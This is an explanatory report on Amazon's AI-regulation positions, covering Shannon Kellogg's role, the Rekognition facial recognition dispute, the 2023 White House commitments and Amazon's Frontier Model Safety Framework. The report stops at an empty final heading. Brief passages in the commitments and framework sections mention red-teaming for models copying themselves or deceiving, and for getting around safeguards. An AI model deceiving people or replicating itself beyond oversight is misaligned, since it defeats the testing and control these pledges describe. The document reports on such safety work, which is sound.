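# Shannon Kellogg and Amazon's positions on AI regulation

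## Who Shannon Kellogg is and who speaks for Amazon on AI policy

Shannon Kellogg is a vice president of public policy at Amazon. He handles government relations for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, in the United States (at the federal, state and local levels), Canada, Mexico, and Central and South America. His team covers artificial intelligence, according to *Shannon Kellogg*, a biography on the website of ITIF, a think tank whose board he sits on. The biography also lists data centers and other infrastructure, energy and sustainability, cybersecurity and data protection, government purchasing and updates to public computer systems, trade and export controls, economic regulation, and worker training.

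Amazon has two interests in AI rules. It develops its own models, both inside AWS and in a unit devoted to artificial general intelligence, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). AWS also rents out the computing power that other companies need for their AI. Much of the recent argument concerns generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. Generative AI products usually rely on a foundation model, a large model that is trained on broad data and can support many different products. A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far.

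Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm and leaves low-risk uses largely alone. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that carries no penalty of its own if the company breaks it. Amazon gave a set of these to the White House in July 2023. Federal preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. In 2025 Congress considered a sweeping form of preemption, a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation, but the Senate struck it from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on July 1 (Hung, *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, 2026). Industry's usual complaint about state laws is that they form a "patchwork". According to Center Forward (2026), a policy group, companies fear that differing requirements will make compliance unworkable and put their wider operations at risk.

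### Kellogg's career

Kellogg entered the technology industry in 1999 and held policy jobs at the Global Internet Project, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Association of America, all industry groups. He then spent nine years at the data storage company EMC and its security division, RSA, finishing as EMC's senior director of government affairs, in charge of its Washington office. He moved to Amazon in October 2012. According to the National Security Institute's biography, *Shannon Kellogg*, he was the first public policy hire for AWS and helped build its public sector business into a multibillion-dollar one. He advised on large bids for government contracts at EMC, RSA and Amazon.

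Kellogg's background is in getting governments to buy computing and to write rules that let them buy it. He recalled in theCUBE's *Conversation has changed as AWS works with government customers to modernize IT* (2019) that when he started at AWS, "a lot of people didn't understand what cloud computing even was".

AI was added to Kellogg's job description later. A biography from the Meridian International Center lists "machine learning" seventh among his subjects. It must date from about 2021, because it gives his experience in the industry as 22 years. AS/COA's *Shannon Kellogg*, from about 2023 by the same reckoning, lists "artificial intelligence" seventh. The current biographies list AI first. The order of a list is weak evidence of how a team spends its days, but it fits what happened to the industry in those years.

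Outside Amazon, he is on the boards of the American Council on Renewable Energy and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which took part in the dispute over facial recognition in Portland, Oregon. He is also vice chairman of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, and a senior fellow at the National Security Institute of George Mason University's law school. His biographies don't give starting dates, but comparing them gives rough ones. He was already on the boards of ITIF, the council and the coalition around 2021, when he was the coalition's secretary and still a visiting fellow at George Mason. By February 2023 he was the coalition's vice chair, the title used in WTOP's *Data centers do more with less (energy)* (2023). He was still on ITIF's board in December 2026.

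### How a company's policy office works

A policy office tries to influence what governments do, and some of its methods produce much more public documentation than others.

Lobbying leaves the smallest public record because it consists mostly of private conversations with legislators, officials and their staff. Federal law requires companies to report each quarter how much they spend on lobbying and which issues they lobby on, but not which side they took. Reporters sometimes find out a company's position. The Star Tribune, for instance, reported in *What Google wants from the Minnesota Legislature* that Amazon wanted the state to ease some environmental rules for backup diesel generators at a data center it was planning in Becker.

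Testimony is better evidence, because it ties a position to a named person and a date. In August 2025 Merle Madrid, a senior manager of public policy at AWS, told a committee of Pennsylvania state senators about the company's plan to invest $20 billion there (*Testimony of Merle Madrid*, 2025). Companies can also testify in writing, as Amazon Web Services (2025) did in a letter to an Oregon House committee on HB 3546, a bill about large users of electricity. The company praised the bill's backers and offered to keep working on the wording. Even on the record, a company can avoid taking a side. The witness list for the Ohio House's *Select Committee on Data Centers Committee Meeting* (2026) identifies Meta's witness as a "proponent" and those from AWS, Google and Microsoft each as an "interested party".

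Amazon makes the case for federal leadership on AI rules in its blog post *Advancing US regulatory leadership for AI in 2024*. Company blog posts usually contain the fullest version of a company's argument, but the writer doesn't have to answer questions about it.

Trade associations and think tanks are less direct sources for Amazon's positions. A trade association speaks for all its members, so readers can rarely tell from its letters which member wanted a given sentence or whether any member objected. Think tanks publish research under their own authors' names. Kellogg's seat on ITIF's board is evidence of a tie between Amazon and ITIF, but not that Amazon chose ITIF's conclusions. ITIF's papers also cannot be treated as statements of Kellogg's opinions.

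Two Amazon job postings suggest how AWS divides its AI policy work. *Principal, AWS Federal & Congressional Affairs, AWS PP, Americas* advertised a lobbying job on the Americas policy team, which Kellogg leads. The job was to strengthen Amazon's federal advocacy for its cloud business and for priorities such as AI and machine learning. *Principal, AWS Global AI Public Policy, AWS Global AI/ML Policy* advertised a job on a separate AI policy team, whose staff develop positions, run campaigns and share expertise with the rest of the company. On this evidence, Kellogg's team presents AI positions to governments in the Americas, but at least some of those positions are developed elsewhere in AWS. The postings don't show how much say he has in them.

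### Who else speaks for Amazon on AI

David Zapolsky, Amazon's chief global affairs and legal officer, is its most senior voice on policy. He joined the company in 1999, became general counsel in 2012, and now oversees its legal, public policy, government relations, compliance and regulatory work worldwide, according to *David Zapolsky*, a profile on the website of the trade association TechNet. He still held the post in April 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Chief Legal Officer Pay Dips Without Biannual Stock Award* (2026) described him as head of the global affairs and legal departments. He speaks publicly about AI fairly often. Amazon's list of his engagements includes a talk on responsible AI in May 2024 and one on faster adoption of AI at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. When Amazon joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of frontier models, he supplied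 the company's statement under an earlier job title.

Michael Punke led public policy for AWS worldwide in 2019, when the company was defending its facial recognition service. He was deputy US trade representative and ambassador to the World Trade Organization from 2010 to 2016, according to the OECD's *Michael Punke*, a speaker's biography. He may well still lead AWS public policy. The Org's *Michael Punke*, an entry in an online directory of company staff, listed him in that job in June 2026, but a third-party directory can easily be out of date. Judging by his title, his responsibilities include Kellogg's.

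Nicole Foster is the AI policy specialist. Elevate Festival's *Nicole Foster*, an undated speaker's page for a Canadian technology event, describes her as leading the direction and strategy of AI policy for AWS globally, leading the company's public policy in Canada, and sitting on the Frontier Model Forum's board. Her title was director, global AI and Canada public policy. Kellogg's region also includes Canada, so their jobs overlap there. Whether she still held the post at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

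Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, is not a policy official, but he has made one of the blunter statements by anyone at the company. He told Bloomberg News in June 2025 that government involvement in AI could limit the scope of Amazon's work in the field, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Executive Says Government Regulation of AI Could Limit Progress*. An April 2026 version of Amazon's published list of top executives includes Schmidt and Zapolsky but not Kellogg, Punke or Foster.

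Kellogg is not the only person at Amazon with his title. The July 2025 directory of the Bellevue Chamber, a business association near Seattle, lists Brian Huseman as vice president of public policy at Amazon, with no mention of AWS. A newspaper reference to "Amazon's vice president of public policy" could therefore mean either man.

Amazon often doesn't name the person speaking for it. In September 2026, while AI companies were publicly arguing about whether to slow down, an unidentified spokesperson told Reuters that Amazon did not see "a choice between progress and safety" and that developers should release models only when they are ready and safe. Amazon did not call for a slowdown. The statement is an official position, but outsiders can't tell who wrote it.

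Two Amazon statements on AI regulation, neither from Kellogg, differ in tone. In its blog post, the company asks for federal leadership on AI rules, while its security chief warns about the possible downsides of regulation.

### What Kellogg himself has said

Kellogg has been a company spokesman for years and has produced a fair amount of material, but very little of it concerns rules for AI.

Kellogg's early interviews are about selling cloud computing to government. In June 2019 he talked to theCUBE, an online video program, about the Defense Department's $10 billion JEDI cloud contract and a new law that opened non-sensitive government data to the public. He accused Oracle, a rival company, of not listening to its customers. A year later he published an opinion piece calling for federal money to modernize the states' computer systems, and he discussed it in an interview written up as *The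 time for modernizing government IT is now, says AWS public-policy VP* (Albertson, 2020). Both interviews took place at AWS events, and AWS paid to sponsor the coverage. Neither write-up mentions the facial recognition dispute, which was going on at the time.

Since 2023, Kellogg's public appearances have mostly been about data centers. The National Security Institute lists fourteen of his press appearances between June 2023 and July 2026, and nearly all of them concern data centers, the electricity for them, or Amazon's spending in a particular state or county. AI appears in only two of the titles, once in the name of a conference and once in the title of a piece on cloud computing, AI and the economy in Argentina. The list has nothing between August 2024 and June 2026, though CES's *Shannon Kellogg* says he was due on a panel about power grids and data centers at the trade show in January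 2026. The other appearances found to be missing from the list cover similar subjects. Magnolia Tribune's *Five minutes with Amazon Web Services’ Shannon Kellogg*, from August 2024, is about why Amazon chose Mississippi for a $10 billion investment and how it would find the energy. *Remarks of Shannon Kellogg* (2026), his speech at a Capitol Hill conference in July 2026, opposed moratoriums on building data centers and did not discuss rules for AI models.

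Testimony would be the most useful evidence, but there seems to be none. Web searches covering Congress, the state legislatures and his years at RSA and EMC found no testimony by Kellogg, on AI or any other subject. These searches could have missed records held in a legislature's own hearing database. Still, the result fits the pattern in the states, where his colleagues testify, as Madrid did in Pennsylvania and Craig Sundstrom did at the Ohio hearing.

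Congressional files do contain one document signed by Kellogg, AWS's *Response to Ranking Member Grassley’s December 17, 2024 Letter* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley had asked AWS for records about the JEDI contract, which the Defense Department had awarded to Microsoft and then canceled in 2021. The response, which does not mention AI, cites six earlier reviews of the contract, maintains that none found wrongdoing by AWS, and questions in a footnote whether the committee had a valid legislative purpose.

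The closest Kellogg has come to discussing AI policy is in an interview with the Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state's agency for attracting business, published in October 2024 as *Data Center Solutions at Scale*. Most of it is about Virginia. He said AWS invested $63.9 billion there from 2011 through 2023, called cloud computing "foundational" to AI, and said he hoped the state would stay friendly to data centers. The interviewer, Meghan Welch, then asked what practices companies should follow to use AI responsibly.

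Kellogg began with education, citing Amazon's machine learning scholarships and its courses on bias and fairness. According to the transcript VEDP published, he then described what developers should do at each stage of an AI system's life. When designing a system, they should define its purpose, set performance criteria and explore its possible effects on users and others. When building it, they should train and tune it repeatedly, evaluate it carefully and consider ways to reduce the risks. He said of this stage that "having that risk-based approach is really, really important". Once the system is in operation, they need safeguards that keep checking its performance, channels for feedback, and human oversight. He had already said that human oversight and control should be promoted at every stage.

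In that last remark, Kellogg was answering Welch's question about good practice inside companies. He described how a developer should build a system, and did not suggest that a legislature should require it or that a regulator should check. He mentioned "regulations" only as one of the things developers should consider, along with training and education. A person could give the same answer while favoring a strict federal AI law or opposing any law at all, so the remark is not evidence that he supports risk-based regulation.

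## Facial recognition: Amazon's proposals for a law and its halt on police use, 2018 to 2021

Before generative AI, Amazon's main public dispute over AI rules concerned Rekognition, the AWS service that analyzes images and can compare faces. Civil rights groups wanted Amazon to stop selling it to police. Amazon refused for two years while asking for a national law, then halted police use in June 2020. None of the company's known statements in the dispute came from Kellogg. Matt Wood, then AWS's general manager for AI, and Punke made most of its case.

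### How Rekognition compares faces

Rekognition finds the face in a picture, crops it and turns it upright. It converts the cropped image into a "face vector", a mathematical representation of the face, and compares that vector with others to produce a similarity score from 0 to 100. A customer can compare two pictures, or search for one face in a collection the customer supplied, such as a police force's mugshots.

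AWS explains in its 2024 description of Rekognition that the service does not decide whether two pictures show the same person. The customer chooses a threshold for Rekognition's scores and treats any score above it as a possible match. Amazon's statements in the dispute usually call this the "confidence threshold". Even a score of 99 doesn't guarantee a correct match, according to AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*.

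A lower threshold catches more true matches, including those from poor photographs, but it also produces more false matches between people who look alike. Comparitech's *Amazon face recognition falsely matches 105 US and UK politicians* reports a 2020 test of this effect. The website compared photos of 530 members of Congress with four sets of 25,000 arrest photos and averaged the results. Rekognition falsely matched 32 members, or 6%, at a threshold of 80% and none at 95%. The same test on 1,429 British politicians produced 73 false matches at 80% and none at 95%.

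Each American search involved more than 13 million comparisons (530 times 25,000), so even a tiny error rate per comparison was enough to falsely match dozens of people. The test could not measure how many true matches Rekognition would miss at the higher threshold, because the database contained no real mugshots of the politicians.

### The ACLU's test of July 2018

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had run the original version of this test two years earlier. It built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and searched it for every member of the House and Senate, using Rekognition's default settings (Snow, 2018, *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*). The test cost $12.33. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress.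 The ACLU asked Congress to halt police use of the technology.

Amazon blamed the confidence threshold, which was 80% by default. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018) called that setting suitable for many general uses but wrong for public safety. He recommended 99% for police and said that officers should treat a match as only one input among others. According to GeekWire, Amazon repeated the test at 99% against a larger collection of 850,000 faces and reported no false matches.

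Amazon's advice had not been consistent, though. *About-Face*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, cites an earlier Amazon blog post, published with a police customer, that used a confidence threshold of 85% in an example of finding persons of interest. After the ACLU published its results, an AWS spokesperson said the company guided police to use at least 95%, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Wood's figure of 99% followed almost immediately, and the ACLU complained that Amazon had gone from 80% to 95% to 99% in 48 hours.

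Wood was right that a higher threshold removes most false matches, and Comparitech's later results support him. But the ACLU had used the setting Amazon supplied, and a police force could do the same. A spokesperson for one known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

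The sheriff's system returned the five closest faces, however low their scores. According to POGO's analysis, Amazon helped design the system. Wood defended the arrangement by saying that people reviewed every lead. An analyst at the sheriff's office, which had about 350,000 mugshots, made the same point in Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). This may be a reasonable way to produce leads, but Amazon was publicly recommending a different practice.

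### The MIT researchers' test of January 2019

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested a different Rekognition feature, which guesses whether a face is a man's or a woman's. It used photographs of members of parliament from an earlier study, in which Joy Buolamwini, of the MIT Media Lab, had helped test systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. The earlier study grouped the faces by sex and skin type, counting the top three of the six grades on the Fitzpatrick scale as "darker". According to MIT News, the three systems had error rates of 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

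All three companies then released new versions with smaller gaps. Amazon, which the first study had not covered, now did much worse than the other three, with an overall error rate of 8.66%. VentureBeat reported that Amazon's Rekognition labeled women as men 19% of the time and darker-skinned women as men 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for Microsoft on darker-skinned women.

In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood called the paper misleading. He objected mainly that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex or the presence of glasses, but had drawn conclusions about facial recognition, which matches one face with another. He said the two used different technology and training data. He also objected that the researchers had not stated their confidence threshold and had used a version of Rekognition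 that predated improvements in November 2018.

Amazon had run two tests of its own. In one, it classified the sex of more than 12,000 faces from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. In the other, it compared photos from parliamentary websites with a collection of a million images and found no false matches at a 99% confidence threshold.

Buolamwini answered that any system that analyzes faces needs checking for bias, and that the two technologies are closely related. She pointed out that older versions of a product can stay in use after an update, and that a system can give a wrong answer a high confidence score. Police can also use a guess about sex to narrow a search. She added that outsiders could not assess Amazon's tests without more information about the photos. In April 2019, a group of researchers including Turing Award winner Yoshua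 Bengio backed her, writing that bias in one kind of system was "cause for concern in the other", especially in policing.

Wood had a point, because the 31% figure is an error rate for guessing sex and doesn't measure the chance that police will arrest the wrong woman. It was still good evidence that Rekognition handled some groups' faces much worse than others, and a good reason to test its face matching independently.

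A follow-up audit, *Saving Face* (2020), supports part of each side's case. On a different set of photos, the accuracy gap between the groups whose sex Amazon's software guessed best and worst had shrunk to half a percentage point. But the audit found large gaps on other tasks, which suggests that companies may fix only the faults that outsiders publicize.

### Punke's guidelines and Bezos's draft law

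Punke set out what Amazon wanted from legislators in February 2019, in AWS's *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*. He supported a national law that would protect civil rights and make governments open about their use of the technology, and he offered five numbered guidelines for it:

1. Users of facial recognition must obey existing law, including the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Fourth Amendment. Punke made customers responsible for this, and noted that AWS could cut off those who broke the law.
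2. Police should have a person review the results. Officers should check a match by hand before deciding to interview or detain anyone, and should never act on a match alone. Unlocking a phone or an office door needs no such review.
3. Police should use a 99% threshold when they identify people, as should anyone using the technology in a way that could threaten civil liberties. This was a recommendation.
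4. Police should publish regular reports on whether and how they use facial recognition, and on the safeguards they have in place.
5. Public and commercial premises that combine video surveillance with facial recognition should put up visible written notices.

An unnumbered part of the post also supports standardized testing by bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that evaluates facial recognition systems. Some news outlets, including GeekWire, counted this as a sixth guideline.

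Most of these duties fall on police forces and other customers rather than on the company that sells the software. The guidelines would not require a warrant for any search or prohibit any use that was already legal. If Congress had enacted all five, Amazon could have gone on selling Rekognition to police much as before. Punke wrote that new technology "should not be banned or condemned because of its potential misuse".

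Punke also claimed that the outside groups had refused to publish their data and test settings. POGO called this false, because the MIT method had been public for about a year. His claim was better supported in the case of the ACLU, which had not released its photos, so Comparitech could not reuse them in 2020.

Amazon's critics also wanted a law, but they wanted police to stop using the technology until Congress passed one. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, presented to a House committee in May, Buolamwini (2019) asked Congress to halt police adoption until rules were in place, and to cover facial analysis as well as recognition. If Congress later approved sensitive uses, she wanted outside testing with separate results for different groups. Besides raising concerns about accuracy, she argued that even an accurate system could help a government watch its citizens.

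In September 2019 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told a reporter at an event for the company's Alexa products that Amazon's lawyers were drafting a law on facial recognition. His remark is evidence that Amazon wanted to shape a federal law. The company released no details of the draft, according to *Amazon Prepares for a Crackdown*, a news item that pointed to Punke's post as the best available clue to its contents.

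### The Portland ban and ITIF

In 2020 the city council of Portland, Oregon, considered banning the use of facial recognition by the city government, and by private businesses in places open to the public, a much stricter approach than Punke's. Amazon lobbied against the ban, and ITIF opposed it in an opinion article. The council passed the ban that September.

ITIF had sided with Amazon before. When the MIT results appeared in January 2019, ITIF (2019) criticized press coverage for confusing facial analysis with facial recognition, and quoted Wood in support. Readers of ITIF's work on facial recognition therefore have good reason to want to know about its ties to Amazon, including Kellogg's board seat.

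There is no sign, though, that Kellogg asked for the Portland article or saw it in advance, and he may not have been on the board when it appeared. ITIF often opposes restrictions on new technology, so it could easily have reached the same view without him.

### The halt on police use

Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition on June 10, 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM had said two days earlier that it would stop selling facial recognition, as Fortune (2020) reported. In a two-paragraph announcement, Amazon said that it had long argued for stronger government rules, that Congress now seemed ready to act, and that a year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". It did not concede that Rekognition was inaccurate or biased.

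The announcement exempted groups that help rescue trafficking victims and find missing children, and named Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Marinus Analytics. Marinus sells anti-trafficking tools to law enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police*, so police could still benefit from Rekognition indirectly.

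The announcement did not define "police". Representative Jimmy Gomez of California, one of the 28 lawmakers in the ACLU's test, wrote to Bezos that month to ask what the moratorium covered, including whether it applied to federal agencies, but his questions went unanswered.

Amazon then wrote the moratorium into its service terms in narrower language, applying it to police departments' use of the face comparison feature "in connection with criminal investigations". That wording appears in archived copies of the terms from June 26, 2020, but not in one from June 24, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. Someone who had read only the announcement could reasonably have thought the halt was broader.

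Congress did not pass a law within the year. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium on police use until further notice, according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The Associated Press reported that the company did not explain why. For police departments, at least, the extension was close to what Buolamwini had asked for in 2019, a halt until rules were in place, but it was a company policy that Amazon could withdraw at any time.

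### Lobbying on state privacy bills

While Amazon was asking for national rules on facial recognition, it was working to weaken state laws on personal data. Reuters reported in November 2021, partly from internal company documents, that Amazon had killed or undermined privacy protections in more than three dozen bills in 25 states. One of the bills, in Washington State, covered biometric data such as face scans and voice recordings. Amazon won so many changes that it expected the resulting 2017 law to have little or no effect on its business, according to one of the documents.

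Amazon replied that the premise of the story was flawed and that Reuters had relied on early, incomplete drafts. It also said it preferred a federal privacy law to differing state laws.

Most of these bills dealt with companies' handling of consumer data, not police use of facial recognition, so the investigation does not show Amazon opposing its own guidelines. It does make the company's support for regulation look more selective. Amazon favored a national law that it could help write but resisted state laws that would have changed how it worked. A real preference for one national standard would explain some of that resistance, but not why Amazon sought exemptions that left a state law with almost no effect on it.

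### The moratorium and the law since 2021

The May 11, 2026 version of the AWS service terms still included the moratorium on police use of Rekognition, with its exception for missing persons. The terms also set conditions for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before acting on an identification in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must train its staff and publish a description of how it uses facial recognition. Except in an emergency, it must also go through an independent review, such as a warrant process, before using Rekognition for sustained surveillance of a particular person.

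Two of Punke's guidelines, on human review and openness, have become contract terms, but his 99% threshold has not. The moratorium probably covers only police departments, because these terms would have little purpose if it covered every agency that investigates crimes.

That distinction mattered in January 2024, when news broke that the FBI was using Rekognition. The Justice Department had described a project to search lawfully acquired images and video for things like nudity, weapons and explosives, without mentioning face comparison. An Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation of the moratorium and that the company had not relaxed it. In the published reply, the spokesperson did not directly address whether the moratorium covered federal agencies, which Gomez had asked in 2020.

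Charles Forrest, a former employee, alleged in a British employment case that Amazon had supplied Rekognition's facial recognition to UK police. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reported that Amazon denied breaking its moratorium on police use. Biometric Update had not verified Forrest's documents.

AWS also closed Rekognition's streaming video feature to new customers on April 30, 2026, according to its *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*. Recent users keep their access, and the change does not affect face comparison of still images.

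Amazon said it was waiting for a federal law, but by the end of 2025 Congress had passed no general law on police use of facial recognition, and most of the specific rules came from states and cities. Some state laws also apply to private companies. AWS's *Biometric Notice and Consent Terms*, last updated in November 2024, cover Rekognition customers and refer to the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which regulates the collection and use of data such as face scans.

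## The White House commitments of July 2023 and Amazon's later safety pledges

At the White House on July 21, 2023, Amazon and six other companies (Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight voluntary commitments on generative AI. Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS, represented Amazon. Kellogg is not known to have commented on the commitments.

### What Amazon promised

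The commitments fill only three pages. To check whether companies kept them, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the text into 30 parts. In outline, the companies promised to:

1. Have their own staff and outside experts "red team" new models, which means attacking a model or trying to make it misbehave. The tests should cover biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical systems, models' ability to copy themselves, and societal harms such as bias.
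2. Work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and set up or join a forum on safety standards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who has them can run the model. Companies should limit access to staff who need it and watch for insider threats.
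4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses, for example through bounties or prizes.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to mark AI-generated audio and visual content, and tools to check whether content came from their systems. The promise does not cover text.
6. Publish reports on their models' capabilities, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, safety tests and risks to society.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy.
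8. Develop advanced AI for problems such as climate change and cancer detection, and support AI education for students and workers.

The July version covered only future models more powerful than any then available, and gave Amazon's Titan models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as examples of the current frontier. Read literally, it let Amazon release a new model weaker than GPT-4 without any of the promised tests. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, which is a much broader promise for a company whose models trail the leaders.

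The commitments did not require companies to get outside approval before a release. They included no penalties or monitoring and did not define how much testing or security was enough. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

In its announcement, Amazon called the commitments "forward-looking" and consistent with how it already developed AI, and it repeated the second point a week later. If so, the promises may have changed little. For instance, Amazon can meet the promise of public reporting partly through its AI Service Cards, which describe for customers what an AI service is for, where it performs poorly and how to use it well. But AWS launched the cards in 2022, before the commitments, so they can't be evidence that the promise changed Amazon's behavior.

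### Did Amazon keep its promises?

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. For each of the 30 parts, a company got one point if its own published material showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored every item, using material available by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

Amazon scored 20 out of 30 points (66.7%), above the average of 53%. It tied with Meta for fifth place, behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%).

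| Commitment | Amazon | Average of 16 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 33% | 35% |
| Sharing information | 75% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 33% | 23% |
| Rewarding outside reports | 50% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 86% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 75% | 55% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 33% | 35% |

Amazon's 66.7% is best read as a measure of how much it had shown publicly, because a zero on an item means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company might have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The wording was also vague enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the items.

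Amazon's perfect score on marking content is more meaningful than most, because many companies got full marks only because they made no audio or visual models. Amazon does make such models and puts invisible watermarks in the output of its image and video generators, Nova Canvas and Nova Reel. Its weak score on red teaming matters more for safety. The researchers credited Amazon for internal testing, but not for outside testing or for covering all the listed risks.

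Amazon also got no credit for sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. In one later report, Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), a single unnamed source told Reuters in June 2026 that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had warned senior US officials about security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models. If the source is right, Amazon shared the kind of information the promise covered, though about another company's models.

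An earlier review by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review relied on the companies' own answers. Six of the first seven signatories, including Amazon, replied to her in 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and public reporting.

### Amazon's reply to the Brennan Center

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon on December 18, 2024, to ask what the company had done to keep its promises. It requested a response to each numbered commitment by January 16. The request also covered an accord against deceptive AI content in elections, which Amazon had signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024.

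Ellen Schrantz replied for Amazon on January 28, after a colleague had blamed staff absences for the delay. Unlike Google's, her answer did not follow the numbering. It also did not mention the election accord. The most useful new information was about red teaming. She wrote that other companies had helped Amazon develop tests for its Nova models, the successors to Titan, in areas such as chemical and biological weapons and deception by models. She also described Amazon's watermarks and its encouragement of researchers who report security flaws.

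On security, though, she mostly described how AWS protects customers' data, which is a selling point for a cloud company. The White House commitment was about preventing the theft of Amazon's own unreleased models. She did not mention model weights or insider threats, one of the areas where Wang and colleagues had found little public evidence.

### Later pledges, 2023 to 2025

The British government asked AI companies to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. One question was when a company would consider it unsafe to continue deploying AI. Amazon replied in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) that measuring the capabilities of frontier models was "an evolving science", and gave no specific level of capability or risk at which it would stop. It judged that Titan added no risk beyond that of internet access alone. It also said it used outside red teaming vendors,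 but did not name them.

Amazon then joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group organized by the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways of testing AI. It promised the institute $5 million in credits for time on Amazon's computers. The consortium does not evaluate commercial products, so membership did not subject Amazon's models to outside review.

In May 2024, Amazon and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for severe risk. This went well beyond the White House commitments, because a company would have to decide in advance what was too dangerous to release.

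The same month, Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in July 2023. The forum's six members were also the six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues, but membership itself helped companies earn a point for sharing information about risks. The forum may have improved its members' behavior, or it may have attracted companies that already did more.

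Amazon has also reported on its practices under a G7 scheme. Its report, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, refers readers to Amazon's own safety framework for details of its evaluations. Amazon reportedly signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. It is unconfirmed whether Amazon signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an international declaration of November 2026.

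### Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, at the time of the AI summit in Paris. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had advised Amazon on the framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Amazon as one of twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025. Amazon promised to review the framework at least once a year, but the February 2025 version appears to be the current one.

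The framework sets three "critical capability thresholds". Two of them depend on "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they could get from an internet search or other existing tools.

- **Weapons:** the model could guide a non-expert well enough to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Hacking:** the model could enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of the subject, to discover valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them.
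- **AI research:** the model could replace human researchers and fully automate the development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks.

These thresholds are high. A model that sped up a trained biologist's work on a weapon, or automated most but not all of AI research, might not cross any of them.

Amazon tests a model during training and again before release. It first tries to find the limits of what the model can do, using automated question sets, expert red teaming and uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who don't. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards, such as filters on its answers and tighter protection of its weights. It then tests the safeguards, and it promises not to release the model until it has found ones that reduce the risk enough.

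If a model crosses a threshold, the evaluation team reports it to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders must approve the safeguards and decide whether to release the model. Outsiders may advise, but Amazon makes the final decision.

The framework restricts public release but not training or internal use. The Seoul commitments went further, with signatories agreeing not to develop a model at all in extreme cases. The framework also covers only models that Amazon develops, which excludes the many models from other companies, including Anthropic, that AWS sells access to.

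### What Amazon's tests found

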